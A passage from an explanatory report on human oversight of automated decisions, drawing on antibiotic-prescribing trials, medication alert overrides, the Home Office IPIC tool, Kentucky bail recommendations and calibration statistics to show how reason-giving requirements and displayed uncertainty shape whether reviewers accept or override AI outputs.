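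The second remedy was a monthly email that compared each clinician's prescribing with that of the colleagues who prescribed least. The third was an on-screen list of other treatments. The researchers randomly assigned practices to receive none, one, two or all three remedies for 18 months. All the clinicians first received some education about the guidelines. The table shows how often they prescribed an antibiotic at visits for these illnesses.

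| | Start | Month 18 | Fall (points) | Extra fall compared with control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 24.1% | 13.1% | 11.0 | |
| Written reasons | 23.2% | 5.2% | 18.1 | 7.0 (2.9 to 9.1) |
| Comparison with peers | 19.9% | 3.7% | 16.3 | 5.2 (1.6 to 6.9) |
| Suggested alternatives | 22.1% | 6.1% | 16.0 | 5.0 (−0.1 to 7.8) |

The fall from 23.2% to 5.2% overstates the prompt's effect, because prescribing also fell by 11 points in the control practices, which had no prompt. The prompt accounts for about 7 points, or roughly two fifths of the raw fall. That estimate subtracts the fall in the control practices and adjusts for earlier trends and for practices that had more than one remedy. The effect is still large. By the end, clinicians with the prompt prescribed an unnecessary antibiotic at about one visit in 19, compared with one in eight in the control practices.

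Part of the fall in the control group's prescribing probably came from the study itself. Jeffrey Gerber, a specialist in children's infectious diseases, noted in The Hospitalist's *Even modest reductions are important* that the control clinicians knew someone was monitoring them and may have cut back for that reason. If so, the trial may understate the prompt's effect in a practice without monitoring. It would also mean that observation alone can change behaviour a good deal.

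*Behavioral interventions to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (Persell, Doctor and colleagues, 2016), a small pilot, supports this reading. It tested the same three remedies on 28 clinicians at one Chicago clinic. Inappropriate prescribing fell from 24.7% to 5.2% in a year, and its odds were nearly the same with the prompt as without it (odds ratio 0.98). Among ten physicians at the clinic who had not joined the study, the rate fell only from 35.3% to 28.6%. The participants had volunteered, taken an online course and received up to $300 a month, so observation is not the only possible explanation.

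The pilot was too small to show whether the prompt had an effect, so it does not contradict the main trial. The clinicians wrote only 46 inappropriate prescriptions during the study year, and the confidence interval for the odds ratio ran from 0.42 to 2.29, which means the prompt could have halved the odds of an inappropriate prescription or doubled them.

### After the prompt was gone

The researchers followed the clinicians in the main trial for 12 months after the interventions ended. Healio's *Long-term interventions needed to reduce inappropriate antibiotic prescribing* (2017) reports the results, using slightly different estimates of the rates at the end of the trial. Among clinicians who had been required to write reasons, the rate of inappropriate prescribing rose from 6.1% to 10.2%, while the control group's rate continued to fall, from 14.2% to 11.8%, and was no longer significantly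 higher. Among clinicians who had received the peer comparison emails, the rate rose only from 4.8% to 6.3% and stayed below the control group's.

The alert seems to have worked mostly by making an unnecessary prescription awkward at the moment of ordering. For 18 months, it had reminded clinicians of the guideline whenever they were about to depart from it. If it had worked mainly by teaching them when antibiotics help, or by giving them a habit of thinking twice, more of the effect should have lasted. Jason Doctor, one of the researchers, told Healio that such measures should stay in place because they cost little.

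### Later trials

*Reducing Care Overuse in Older Patients Using Professional Norms and Accountability* (Persell, Petito and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to a replication. The study randomised 60 practices with 371 clinicians. It used a similar prompt for PSA blood tests, which screen for prostate cancer, in men aged 76 or older, and for urine tests without a specific reason in women aged 65 or older. After 18 months, the annual rate of PSA testing had fallen by 8.7 per 100 patients relative to the control group, and the rate of these urine tests by 5.5.

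Some of the improvement in urine testing may reflect better documentation rather than less testing, as Persell and colleagues acknowledge. The researchers counted a test as unexplained if the record contained no relevant diagnosis, so a clinician could improve the figure by ordering the same test and recording a symptom. The overall rate of urinalysis among older women did fall, but only by 1.0 per 100 patients. An organisation that judges AI review by whether overseers have filled in their reasons could easily mistake better documentation for better decisions.

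The alerts also warned of harms and told clinicians what most of their colleagues did, so the trial cannot isolate the effect of the written reasons. The researchers cite a trial by Ho and colleagues in which alerts that only stated the recommendations did not significantly reduce overuse. This makes it plausible that the extra elements helped, but it doesn't show whether the writing was one of those that did. HealthDay's *Effect of Behavioral Intervention on Reducing Care Overuse in Seniors Not Sustained* (2025) reports that in the year after the researchers switched the alerts off, PSA testing rose again while the effect on urine testing lasted.

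In the antibiotic trial, control clinicians saw no alert, so its result combines the effect of a reminder with the effect of having to give a reason. A trial on opioid painkillers separates the two effects better. Kraemer, Althouse and colleagues (2022), in *Effect of Different Interventions to Help Primary Care Clinicians*, showed every clinician an alert with a guideline when they ordered an opioid for a patient with new pain who had not received an opioid in the past year. Clinicians in only some of the 48 practices were also asked for a written reason.

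Clinicians prescribed an opioid to 4.2% of patients in the practices with the guideline alone and to 3.6% in those that added only the written reason. After adjustment, requiring a reason had no statistically significant effect (odds ratio 0.74, confidence interval 0.46 to 1.18). This is not clear evidence that the requirement fails, because prescribing was already far below the 15% to 20% the researchers had expected, which left little to reduce. The health systems had also asked the researchers to leave out the default meant to embarrass clinicians who gave no reason, so the record did not show when a clinician typed nothing.

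Across all the groups, clinicians went ahead with the prescription 88% of the time after seeing the alert. Kraemer and colleagues suspect the clinicians had already decided before they started to enter the order. A loan officer whose text box opens only after he clicks "decline" has also decided before he is asked for his reasons.

### What the doctors wrote

Researchers involved in three such projects also read what clinicians had typed. *A Qualitative Description of Clinician Free-Text Rationales Entered within Accountable Justification Interventions* examines 560 reasons from pilot studies on opioids, risky combinations of medicines in older patients, and unnecessary tests. The reasons averaged 29 characters, slightly shorter than the entry "tolerated in past, short course". Some gave only a diagnosis, such as "anxiety". Others would fit almost any patient, such as "benefits outweigh risk"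 or "discussed". A few were detailed enough for a colleague to follow the decision.

Three physicians rated whether each reason described an appropriate decision, and classed 65% of the reasons as uncertain. They had only the typed text, without the rest of the patient's record, and a short reason may have been clear beside the notes from the visit. But an auditor reading overseers' reasons in a spreadsheet would have the same difficulty, and would have to open the case file to tell whether a decision was sound.

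The reasons were useful for improving the alerts. When clinicians repeatedly gave a good reason for ignoring an alert, the people who maintained the software could add an exception so that it stopped appearing in such cases. A bank could also use its officers' reasons to find out what its model keeps missing, even if writing them did not make the officers more careful.

### Warnings that doctors click through

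Hospitals have used software to ask clinicians for reasons on a far larger scale, with much worse results. When a doctor orders a medicine, the software may warn of an allergy, a drug interaction or an unusual dose. The doctor can often override the warning by choosing a reason from a menu.

*Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) analysed two and a half years of medication alerts at two hospitals in Saudi Arabia. Clinicians overrode 95.2% of 4.4 million alerts. For 38% of the overrides, they chose the menu option for giving no reason. For another 43%, they chose "Physician Approved Override", which only restates that a physician overrode the alert. So about four in five overrides came with no information about why. Clinicians typed their own entry for 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries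 were meaningless strings such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

Doctors at other hospitals and clinics have given reasons that sound more sensible. *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* found that physicians overrode 92% of 7,098 interaction alerts. Their most common reason, given for a third of overrides, was that they would monitor the patient. "Will monitor" is also among the most common reasons in *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, a review of 23 studies. Nobody can tell from the entry alone whether the physician went on to monitor the patient.

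A respectable reason also doesn't make an override appropriate. In *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, reviewers judged 158 of 496 overrides in primary care inappropriate because the drugs put patients at risk of harms such as seizures or a sharp fall in blood pressure. The most common reason doctors gave across all 496 overrides was again "will monitor as recommended", at 44%.

Two pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides from the Saudi hospitals against patients' records and judged 79.5% appropriate, so carelessness alone does not explain the overrides. The sample included similar numbers of most types of alert, so this is not the rate for all overrides. Nearly 80% of the 4.4 million alerts warned of duplicate drugs, and many of these were pointless. For instance, a physician who wanted to give 9 milligrams of warfarin had to combine tablets of different strengths, and the software could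 flag each addition as a duplicate.

People who see too many unimportant warnings begin to dismiss the important ones too, which hospitals call alert fatigue. On the Saudi wards, the software produced 323 alerts for every 100 medicines ordered. A doctor who ordered 30 medicines in a day would see about 97 alerts, and giving each of them 30 seconds would take 48 minutes. Dismissing them at once is usually harmless and saves most of that time. But about one alert in 365 concerned a known drug allergy, and the doctors overrode 91% of those too. The pharmacists judged only 62% of the allergy overrides they checked to be appropriate.

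Alert fatigue has much the same cause as automation bias, although it leads doctors to reject the software's recommendations instead of following them. The doctors have learned that a careful look rarely changes anything, so they do whatever is quickest. Many organisations judge AI oversight by how often reviewers override the system, and by that measure a doctor who overrides 95% of alerts without looking carefully would seem highly independent.

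### Why one prompt worked and the others did not

The most obvious difference is how often clinicians had to give a reason. The antibiotic trial recorded 16,959 relevant visits over 18 months, fewer than four per clinician per month. Even at the original prescribing rate, a clinician would have ordered an unnecessary antibiotic only about once a month, and writing a sentence that often is much less work than explaining dozens of overrides a day.

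The antibiotic prompt was also usually right. It appeared only for diagnoses where the guideline advised against antibiotics, and in the pilot the researchers suppressed it for patients with chronic conditions that the guideline did not cover. Clinicians therefore had little reason to learn to ignore it.

The antibiotic prompt and medication alerts also differ in which choice takes less effort. A clinician who wanted to avoid writing could cancel the antibiotic, as the guideline recommended. With a medication alert, picking the first item on a menu is often the least work, while heeding the warning means finding another drug or dose. The antibiotic prompt could also embarrass clinicians, because colleagues could read their reason or see that they gave none. "Physician Approved Override" is unlikely to embarrass anyone because it appears 1.8 million times.

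No trial has varied these features one at a time, so it is unclear which matter most. The opioid trial is only weak evidence that the visible default is important, because it also differed from the antibiotic trial in many other ways.

### What carries over to AI oversight

The antibiotic trial shows that asking busy professionals for a written reason that others would see, along with a reminder, can change what they do. But AI oversight may need a different kind of change. The software advised against the prescription, so a clinician who typed a reason was overriding its advice, and the prompt made overrides less common. If a bank copied the design exactly, its loan officers would agree with the model more often.

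For antibiotics, this was an improvement because the right answer was known in advance. By the guideline's standard, almost every prescription that the prompt prevented was a mistake. The prompt could therefore work just by making prescribing more trouble than not prescribing, even if it did not help clinicians tell which patients needed an antibiotic. The closest thing to a test of whether it helped them do so was a safety check in the pilot, which found eight visits where an antibiotic might have helped but the clinician had not prescribed one. These visits were spread evenly across the groups, but eight are far too few to show whether the prompt reduced inappropriate prescriptions without also reducing appropriate ones.

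An overseer of AI decisions does not know in advance which answers are right. A loan officer who used to accept every recommendation from a model, and must now write a reason for each acceptance, might override a few recommendations largely at random to write less. If the model is usually right, these overrides would add more errors than they removed.

He would also have to write a reason for every file he still accepted, even though the model would be right about nearly all of them. His situation would be much more like that of the doctors who got medication alerts than that of the doctors who got the antibiotic prompt, and his reasons would probably soon resemble "benefits outweigh risk". The antibiotic prompt could be rare because a guideline had already identified the doubtful orders. To ask for reasons that rarely, the bank would need a way to tell which of the model's outputs deserve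 a second look.

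## What happens when only disagreement with the AI must be explained?

The antibiotic prompt was a one-sided requirement, meaning that the overseer must explain either overriding the software or accepting its output, but not both. Without a guideline to show which choice is usually right, such a requirement makes one answer easier to give, whether or not it is correct. A bank might well adopt one too, requiring reasons only for overrides, since these are rare and look like the decisions that need explaining.

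### What a reason costs

Suppose a loan officer has read a file and thinks the model is wrong with probability q. If all errors are equally bad, correcting a wrong output gains 1 and overturning a right one loses 1. His expected gain from overriding is q − (1 − q), or 2q − 1. This is positive when q is above 0.5, so he should override whenever he thinks the model is more likely wrong than right.

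Suppose he has to write a reason for each override, and c is how much the effort bothers him on the same scale. If c is 0.2, writing the reason bothers him a fifth as much as leaving an error in place. He will override only if 2q − 1 is greater than c, so q has to exceed (1 + c)/2, which is 0.6. If he has to write a reason only when he accepts, the threshold falls to (1 − c)/2, or 0.4. If he has to write one either way, the effort no longer favours either choice and the threshold is 0.5 again.

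The requirement also affects whether the reviewer reads the file. Suppose one output in ten is wrong, reading the file always reveals the error, and correcting it is worth 1 to him. Suppose also that writing a reason takes effort equal to 0.2 on the same scale. With no requirement, reading gains him 0.1 on average, so it is worthwhile if it takes less effort than that. If overrides need a reason, the average gain falls to 0.08, because each error he finds is worth only 0.8 after the effort of writing. If acceptances need a reason instead, the average gain rises to 0.12, because finding an error also saves him the writing.

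| Reason required for | He overrides if q is above | He reads the file if that costs less than |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| Overriding only | 0.6 | 0.08 |
| Accepting only | 0.4 | 0.12 |
| Both | 0.5 | 0.10 |

If a reason takes little effort to write, requiring one does limited damage as long as the officer judges his own doubts well, because it changes his decision only on files where accepting and overriding are almost equally good. Suppose he puts q at 0.55 on 20 files. If he is right, overriding them all would correct 11 errors and create 9. If he must give a reason only for overrides, he accepts them all instead, which leaves the bank with two more errors than necessary. Requiring a reason only for acceptances does equal harm on 20 files where q is 0.45, because he then overrides them all, correcting 9 errors and creating 11.

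But an officer with forty files waiting may find writing a paragraph so annoying that c is 0.8 for him, which puts the threshold at 0.9. He would then accept an output even if he thought it had an 80% chance of being wrong.

Blame can raise the threshold for overriding even when no writing is required. If the officer follows the model and the loan goes bad, he can point out that the model recommended it, while a bad override is entirely his own. Suppose he therefore bears half the blame for accepting a wrong output and all of it for a wrong override. If q is the probability that the output is wrong, his expected blame is 0.5q for accepting and 1 − q for overriding, so he overrides only if q is above two thirds. If he also has to write a reason for overriding, and the effort matters as much to him as 0.2 of the full blame, the threshold becomes 0.8. Requiring reasons for both choices would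 bring it back down to two thirds but no further, because he would still bear less blame for accepting a wrong output.

All of this assumes that writing a reason takes effort but has no other effect. If writing it made the officer notice something in the file, q would change, and the earlier evidence does not show how often that happens.

### A menu of reasons at the Home Office

The UK Home Office, the ministry responsible for immigration, uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), whose screens require officials to give a reason only when they disagree with the tool. IPIC applies "business rules", which include or exclude people's records on set conditions, and does not learn from data. It produces a ranked list of people whom officials might consider for a particular action. The department says the wider programme should save staff the time they now spend looking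 for the next suitable case.

The Home Office's *IPIC* (2023), a training guide for the teams that handle people who must report regularly to an immigration centre, explains how officials accept or reject a recommendation. To accept one, an official clicks "accept" and then "confirm". To reject one, the official must also tick at least one reason from a menu or, if none fits, choose "reason not listed" and explain. The guide describes adding further detail in a box as desirable but optional. Officials must also give a reason for putting a case on hold. Before taking any of these steps, they are supposed to check the department's main case records, especially the notes, as well as the data that IPIC displays.

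In October 2024, the campaign group Privacy International argued in *Automating the hostile environment* that this difference pushes officials towards accepting recommendations. It asked what would stop staff with targets and backlogs from approving them when that is so much less work. The group also pointed out that officials have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance. The effect of that is less clear, since an official who knows that an acceptance soon becomes final has a reason to hesitate before accepting.

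How much less work acceptance involves is also uncertain. Ticking a box takes seconds, so c may be nearer 0.02 than 0.2, which would give a threshold of 0.51. Accepting creates work of its own, because the official then has to book the action in the case system. If both choices cost effort, only the difference between them matters, and the threshold is

(1 + cost of rejecting − cost of accepting) ÷ 2

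An official who finds the booking more tedious than the menu would lean towards rejection if effort were the only consideration. Fear of blame seems the more plausible pressure to accept, because only a rejection leaves a reason that a manager can question later.

The two possible errors are also unequally harmful. If acting against the wrong person is three times as bad as failing to act against the right one, an official should reject a recommendation to act whenever the chance that it is wrong exceeds a quarter. An official who rejects only recommendations that are more likely wrong than right is already too deferential, even before having to explain disagreement through a menu.

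*Decision notice* (2024), a freedom-of-information ruling by the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), records the Home Office's reply. The department says that IPIC only makes recommendations. The department says it encourages staff to reject those they find inappropriate and sets no targets for acceptances or rejections. Accepting a recommendation does not trigger the action, since staff still have to enter it elsewhere. The department also checks a random sample of the data or rules every year.

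Having no target for acceptances removes one motive for rubber-stamping, but staff who have to get through a certain number of cases could still favour accepting because it is quicker. The extra step after acceptance gives someone another chance to stop, but it adds little protection if the same official takes it a minute later without looking at the case again.

The two sides also disagree about what IPIC recommends. The Home Office says the tool does not recommend whether to grant or refuse an application or bail, or what bail conditions to set. Privacy International reads the training materials as showing that the tool makes recommendations on bail conditions, deportations and the scheme for EU citizens settled in the UK. The ICO accepted the Home Office's account, but it was deciding whether the department could withhold parts of some documents and did not examine how well officials carried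 out their reviews.

Privacy International's *Complaint against the UK's automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed with the ICO on 18 August 2025, covers IPIC and a second tool, which recommends whether people on immigration bail should keep wearing a GPS ankle tag. The group alleges that unclear guidance and "design nudges" lead caseworkers to accept recommendations with little scrutiny, and that in some cases human involvement may be so limited that the decision is in effect fully automated. According to Computer Weekly's *ICO investigates lawfulness of algorithms used in immigration enforcement*, the complaint asks the regulator to stop the Home Office from using personal data in the two tools. Staff used the tagging tool for more than 1,700 reviews in 80 days of 2023.

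Computer Weekly reported that the ICO was investigating, but the regulator does not appear to have announced a decision by early December 2026. *Automated Discrimination* (Chiusi, 2026), a report for the Open Rights Group, another campaign organisation, still lists IPIC among the tools the immigration system is trialling or using, and calls it opaque. Determining whether officials rubber-stamp IPIC's recommendations would require data on how often they accept them and how many of the accepted recommendations are wrong.

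The regulator has since criticised the Home Office over a different system, which made errors very hard to report. The ICO's *Home Office reprimanded after personal information failings at UK border* (2026) concerns Helios, a watch-list system that border staff began to use in October 2024. Under the previous system, a dedicated team corrected wrong records in real time. With Helios, staff had to report an error to whoever owned the original data, but the department had not set up a dedicated way to do so. It had also told staff to leave personal information out of their reports, which made it virtually impossible to say whose record was wrong.

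In the first ten days, staff sent 87 requests to the old team, which could no longer correct the records. The Home Office acknowledged that others may not have reported errors because they did not know how. Travellers faced extra checks at the border because of inaccurate records. Even an officer who was quite certain that a record was wrong could have no workable way to act on it. Effectively, no level of certainty was enough, which is a far greater obstacle than having to choose a reason from a menu.

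### Kentucky's bail judges

Researchers have studied a similar rule in the US state of Kentucky in much more detail. When the police arrest someone there, a court officer phones a judge within 24 hours and describes the defendant and the alleged offence. The judge decides within minutes whether to require money bail, a sum the defendant must post to leave jail before trial. A checklist gives each defendant points, such as seven for having another case pending, and converts the total into a low, moderate or high risk of missing court or being arrested again.

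Until June 2011, the officer could mention the risk level but did not have to. A new law then required the officer to state it during the call and recommended that judges not require money bail from anyone at low or moderate risk. The law made no recommendation for high-risk defendants. A judge who wanted money bail against the recommendation had to give a reason, but a few spoken words such as "flight risk" were enough.

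Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, estimated the effect of the recommendations using about 131,000 cases from March 2011 to June 2013. The formula for the risk score stayed the same throughout. Under the 2011 law, police also had to issue citations instead of making arrests for many minor offences, so Albright excluded those offences to keep the cases before and after comparable.

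The main comparison was between the change among low- and moderate-risk cases and the change among high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. By this measure, the law increased lenient decisions (those without money bail) by about 50%. A second comparison was limited to defendants near the cutoff, where a score of 13 brought a recommendation of leniency and a score of 14 did not. The increase in that group was about 40%.

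Part of the increase could have come from judges who heard the risk level for the first time because the law now required it. To adjust for this, Albright compared bail decisions on either side of the boundary between low and moderate risk. Defendants on the two sides have different risk levels but get the same recommendation, so a jump in bail decisions there shows that judges are using the levels. The size of the jump before the law and after it implies that judges had already used the levels in about 80% of cases. After this adjustment, the recommendations alone increased lenient bail by 30% to 40% in cases near the upper boundary.

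A simpler check supports the same conclusion. A judge learns nothing new from the label "low risk" when a defendant is charged with a minor offence and has no pending cases, convictions or missed court dates. Lenient bail for such defendants still rose by about 15 percentage points.

Albright thinks the recommendations changed the consequences judges face for mistakes. Everyone can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime, but nobody can show that a person kept in jail would have behaved well. Judges therefore have a reason to be harsh, and a recommendation of leniency helps protect them from blame because they can say they followed the legislature. Albright also gives an example in which departing from a risk assessment drew blame. After a Milwaukee prosecutor's office set low bail for a man who went on to kill, the prosecutor faced calls for removal, partly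 because the bail did not fit the assessment.

This is the same unequal blame as in the loan officer's example, but here it offset an earlier imbalance. The recommendation may have moved judges closer to a sensible threshold. Whether it did depends on how many people a state should release, which cannot be determined from a risk score. About 90% of cases were at low or moderate risk, and the legislature could have set the cutoff anywhere. Albright calculates that, to match the judges' existing practice, the legislature would have had to recommend leniency only for scores below 4, not below 14.

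After the law, judges still went against the recommendation in about half of the cases involving low- and moderate-risk defendants. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) reports that they released only 32% of these defendants without money bail before the law, and a 50% increase on that is 48%. Megan Stevenson, a legal scholar and economist who studied the law earlier, also found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that judges often overrode the recommendation. The change in how they set bail faded as they returned to their old habits.

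Both findings can be true because the studies measured different things. Albright measured how far the recommendations moved judges, while Stevenson also looked at where the judges ended up and what happened to the defendants. Agreement can rise a lot from a low starting point and still leave a great deal of disagreement. Stevenson found only a small increase in the share of defendants who left jail before trial, which is not so surprising because many defendants who have to post bail can do so and would have been released anyway. She also found that missed court dates and crime before trial increased. The law clearly made judges agree with the tool more often, but the evidence that it improved their decisions is much weaker.

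Albright's comparisons, including the estimate of 30% to 40%, can't separate the effect of having to give a reason from the effect of the recommendation itself. Both began on the same day for the same defendants, and high-risk defendants had neither. The effort of giving a reason could in principle explain part of the estimate, because a judge who has to say something in order to require money bail will require it slightly less often.

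Saying "flight risk" takes almost no effort, though, so effort probably doesn't explain much. The spoken reason may matter more because it identifies the judge as the person who departed from the recommendation. If so, requiring a reason and exposing the overseer to blame are not really separate influences.

Other evidence also suggests that advice changes decisions even when it contains no new information. Albright cites a study by Hausman of American immigration detention, in which the authorities released people half as often after their software stopped recommending release. The software's predictions changed at the same time, however, so the recommendation may not explain all of the drop. Albright also describes work by Bushway, Owens and Piehl on advisory sentencing guidelines. In their study, recommendations that were too high or too low because of a miscalculation still influenced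 the sentence, so a judge who is reluctant to depart from a recommendation will sometimes pass on its errors.

### When overriding takes real work

The Kentucky judges could override in seconds. Overriding was harder for the child-welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, mentioned in Green's survey of oversight policies. They answer calls reporting possible abuse or neglect and use a risk score to help decide whether the county should investigate. The default for the highest scores was to investigate, and staff needed a supervisor's approval to drop such a case.

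A technical fault caused the tool to show some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova later worked out the correct scores and published their results in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020). Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score shown was wrong, even when they had to go to a supervisor to depart from it. So they were not simply overturning right and wrong scores alike.

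Unlike the participants in the Swiss guessing experiment, these overseers had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's history, so a wrong score could conflict with something they knew. In the model, such a conflict brings q close to 1, and then even a demanding approval rule does not stop an override. The rule would matter most when doubts are milder. Nobody varied the rule, however, so we can't tell how many more wrong scores staff would have rejected if they hadn't needed approval.

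Talking to a supervisor takes more effort than filling in a text box, but it brings in a second person who may know the family or spot a weak argument. It resembles the interviews in the accountability experiments more than it resembles IPIC's menu, and it might lead to better overrides as well as fewer.

The cleanest evidence on effort comes from the experiment in the *International AI Safety Report* in which 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had extracted from documents. The researchers randomly assigned some people only to flag wrong figures and others to also enter the right ones. Agreeing with the AI took the same effort in both groups, but people who had to enter the right figure corrected fewer of the AI's errors.

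Corrections dropped, as the model predicts, and because participants were randomly assigned, differences in conscientiousness cannot explain the drop. Fear of blame is also an unlikely explanation, since nobody was going to question an anonymous participant about one figure. But the extra work was correcting the figure, not explaining why it was wrong. Finding the right number in a table may be more or less tiresome than typing a sentence, so a bank can learn little about its own form from the size of the effect. The result does show that people will accept errors to avoid work that comes only with disagreement.

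### The case for asking only about overrides

An organisation may still have good reasons to want fewer overrides. The analysis above assumed that the officer's doubts are accurate, but often they are not. If the AI is in fact wrong on only 6 of the 20 files where he puts q at 0.55, overriding all 20 would correct 6 errors and create 14. If the effort of giving a reason leads him to accept all 20 instead, the bank avoids a net 8 errors.

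The Swiss participants' changes made the estimates slightly worse on average, so having to explain each change would probably have improved their answers by discouraging changes. Recording judges' reasons might also help expose the racial bias that Green describes in their overrides, if the reasons are more specific than "flight risk".

The weakness of this argument is that the effort of explaining an override deters overseers according to how sure they feel. It deters the officer when his confidence is 0.55 but not when it is 0.9, which helps only if he is right more often when he feels surer. The Swiss participants became more confident but not more accurate when they could change the estimates, and a prejudiced judge may feel no doubt at all.

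One-sided rules also require fewer reasons. A reviewer who overrides the AI in 50 of 1,000 cases writes 50 reasons. If he had to explain acceptances too, he would write 1,000, and most would probably be as empty as the reasons doctors picked to dismiss medication alerts. Reasons for overrides are also more likely to contain information the software lacked.

As with the clinicians' alerts, such reasons can show where the system goes wrong. Faults may be straightforward to fix in a system built from explicit rules, because somebody can rewrite an IPIC rule if officials keep ticking the same reason to reject its recommendations. A menu makes the reasons easy to count, and the "reason not listed" option lets officials report faults that the designers did not expect.

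But such a record covers only the errors that overseers noticed and thought worth the trouble of rejecting. In the example from the first section, reviewer A overrides 45 of the 100 wrong outputs, so the record contains her reasons for those 45 and nothing about the 55 she accepted. If the form discourages her from overriding and she rejects only 30, the record will make the system look better even though more of its errors are getting through.

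An organisation could also ask for reasons on a random sample of acceptances. With one in 20 sampled, a reviewer who accepts 950 outputs would write about 48 extra reasons, roughly as many as she writes for overrides. An auditor could then compare the two sets of reasons. But the sampling would barely change the reviewer's incentives. If the effort of writing a reason is 0.2, the average effort per acceptance would be only 0.01, and the threshold for overriding would fall from 0.6 to 0.595.

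Making overrides quicker to explain would do far more. If a short menu cuts the effort of explaining from 0.2 to 0.02, the threshold drops to 0.51, and the organisation still learns why people disagree. The menu would not help much if most of the pressure came from blame. For an officer who bears only half the blame when he follows the model, it would lower the threshold from 0.8 to 0.68. If a bank questioned its officers about every override that went wrong, but never about the errors they had let through, they would keep deferring to the model however short the form was.

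## What does a confidence interval tell an overseer, and how is it calculated?

A shorter form makes it easier for a loan officer to reject an output he doubts, but it doesn't help him work out which outputs to doubt. Displayed uncertainty might help with that. It is usually a range when the prediction is a number and a probability when the prediction is a category. Ranges are easy to mix up because a range for an average and a range for one person look the same on a screen and may both be labeled "95%".

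### A range for the average and a range for one person

Suppose a bank wants to predict how much money an applicant will have left each month after her regular expenses. It has records of 100 past customers with the same profile, who had 500 euros left on average. The standard deviation, which measures how far individuals typically are from the average, was 100 euros.

A confidence interval shows how precisely the bank knows the average for all customers of this kind. Averages of 100 customers vary much less than individual customers do, with a standard deviation of 100 ÷ √100, or 10 euros. If the variation roughly follows a bell curve, a 95% interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 20 euros, on each side of the sample average, from 480 to 520. The 95% means that if the bank drew many samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of those intervals would contain the true average.

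A prediction interval should contain the figure for one new customer. She may differ from the average as much as anyone else, and the bank doesn't know the average exactly. The two sources of error combine as follows:

√(100² + 10²) ≈ 100.5, and 1.96 × 100.5 ≈ 197

The 95% prediction interval therefore runs from about 303 to 697 euros.

Suppose the loan would cost her 400 euros a month. About one in six customers like her has less than 400 euros left, but an officer who saw "500, 95% interval 480 to 520" would probably conclude that she can easily afford it. More data would make the confidence interval even more misleading to him. With 10,000 records it would shrink to about ±2, while the prediction interval would still be ±196.

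A confidence interval is useful to a manager who wants to know whether a type of customer can afford a product on average. An overseer who reviews individual cases needs a prediction interval, but official guidance may point them to a confidence interval instead. The ICO's *Task 5*, guidance on training staff who use AI in decisions, names "confidence intervals and error bars" as the indicators of uncertainty staff should understand, and does not mention prediction intervals. It also warns that AI results are generalisations about populations, which staff must apply to a particular person's circumstances.

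In *How Visualizing Inferential Uncertainty Can Mislead Readers About Treatment Effects*, Hofman, Goldstein and Hullman (2020) found that people who saw confidence intervals overestimated a treatment's effect, and were willing to pay more for it, compared with people who saw prediction intervals. Statistical training may not prevent this. Zhang, Heck and colleagues report in *An illusion of predictability in scientific results* that even experts confuse the precision of an estimate with the predictability of individual outcomes. A bank would probably do better to display the right interval than to teach its officers the difference between the two.

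### Confidence scores and calibration

Outputs such as "approve" and "decline" have no range around them, so the system may show a confidence score instead. Calibration is how well such scores match the system's actual accuracy. Under the definition in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026), a well-calibrated model should be correct 80% of the time when it assigns a probability of 80%.

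The table shows two imaginary systems that each decide 1,000 cases and get 100 wrong. Both give the same scores equally often.

| Stated confidence | Outputs | Wrong outputs, informative scores | Wrong outputs, uninformative scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98% | 500 | 10 | 50 |
| 90% | 300 | 30 | 30 |
| 70% | 200 | 60 | 20 |
| All | 1,000 | 100 | 100 |

The informative scores are perfectly calibrated. An officer who opened only the 200 files with the lowest scores would come across 60 of the 100 errors. With the uninformative scores he would come across 20, the same as if he had picked 200 files at random. Both systems have an average confidence of 90% and are right 90% of the time, so a bank that compared only those averages would notice nothing wrong.

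Researchers often use expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy across bands of scores, weighted by the number of outputs in each band. It is zero for the informative scores and 8 percentage points for the uninformative ones. But it would also be zero for a system that gave every output a score of 90%, which would not help the officer choose files. To help with that choice, the system also has to give lower scores to its wrong answers than to its right ones.

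The Brier score, which the forecasting tournament used, reflects both properties. For confidence scores, the usual version is the average of (p − y)², where p is the stated confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The informative scores have the best result, 0.079, compared with 0.090 for a constant 90% and 0.101 for the uninformative scores.

Calibrated scores change which files are worth reading. In the earlier example, one output in ten was wrong, so the officer gained 0.1 on average from reading any file. With the informative scores, he gains 0.3 on average from reading a file scored at 70%, but only 0.02 from one scored at 98%. If the effort of reading a file is equivalent to 0.1, he should read the first and can reasonably skip the second.

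The score alone does not justify an override, though. If there are two possible answers and both kinds of error are equally bad, a calibrated system picks the answer it rates as more probable, so its confidence never falls below 50%. Before the officer opens the file, his best choice is therefore to accept the system's answer, and any reason to disagree has to come from the file.

An organisation also has to decide what happens when a confidence score is low. The EDPS notes that a system may detect high uncertainty and still carry on because it has no mechanism for passing the case to a person.

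Some displays put a range around the score itself, which is also called a "confidence interval". In *Using AI Uncertainty Quantification to Improve Human Decision-Making*, Marusich, Bakdash and colleagues (2023) ran their model on 100 slightly altered copies of each case and showed participants a 95% confidence interval for the resulting probabilities. Such an interval shows how much the score moves when the inputs change a little. It cannot contain the outcome, because an applicant either repays or doesn't. The researchers used the correct answers to check the quality of the ranges before showing them to anyone. They call it "reckless and naive" to use the method without those answers, which a bank still deciding on a loan does not have.

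### Chance in the outcome and gaps in the model's knowledge

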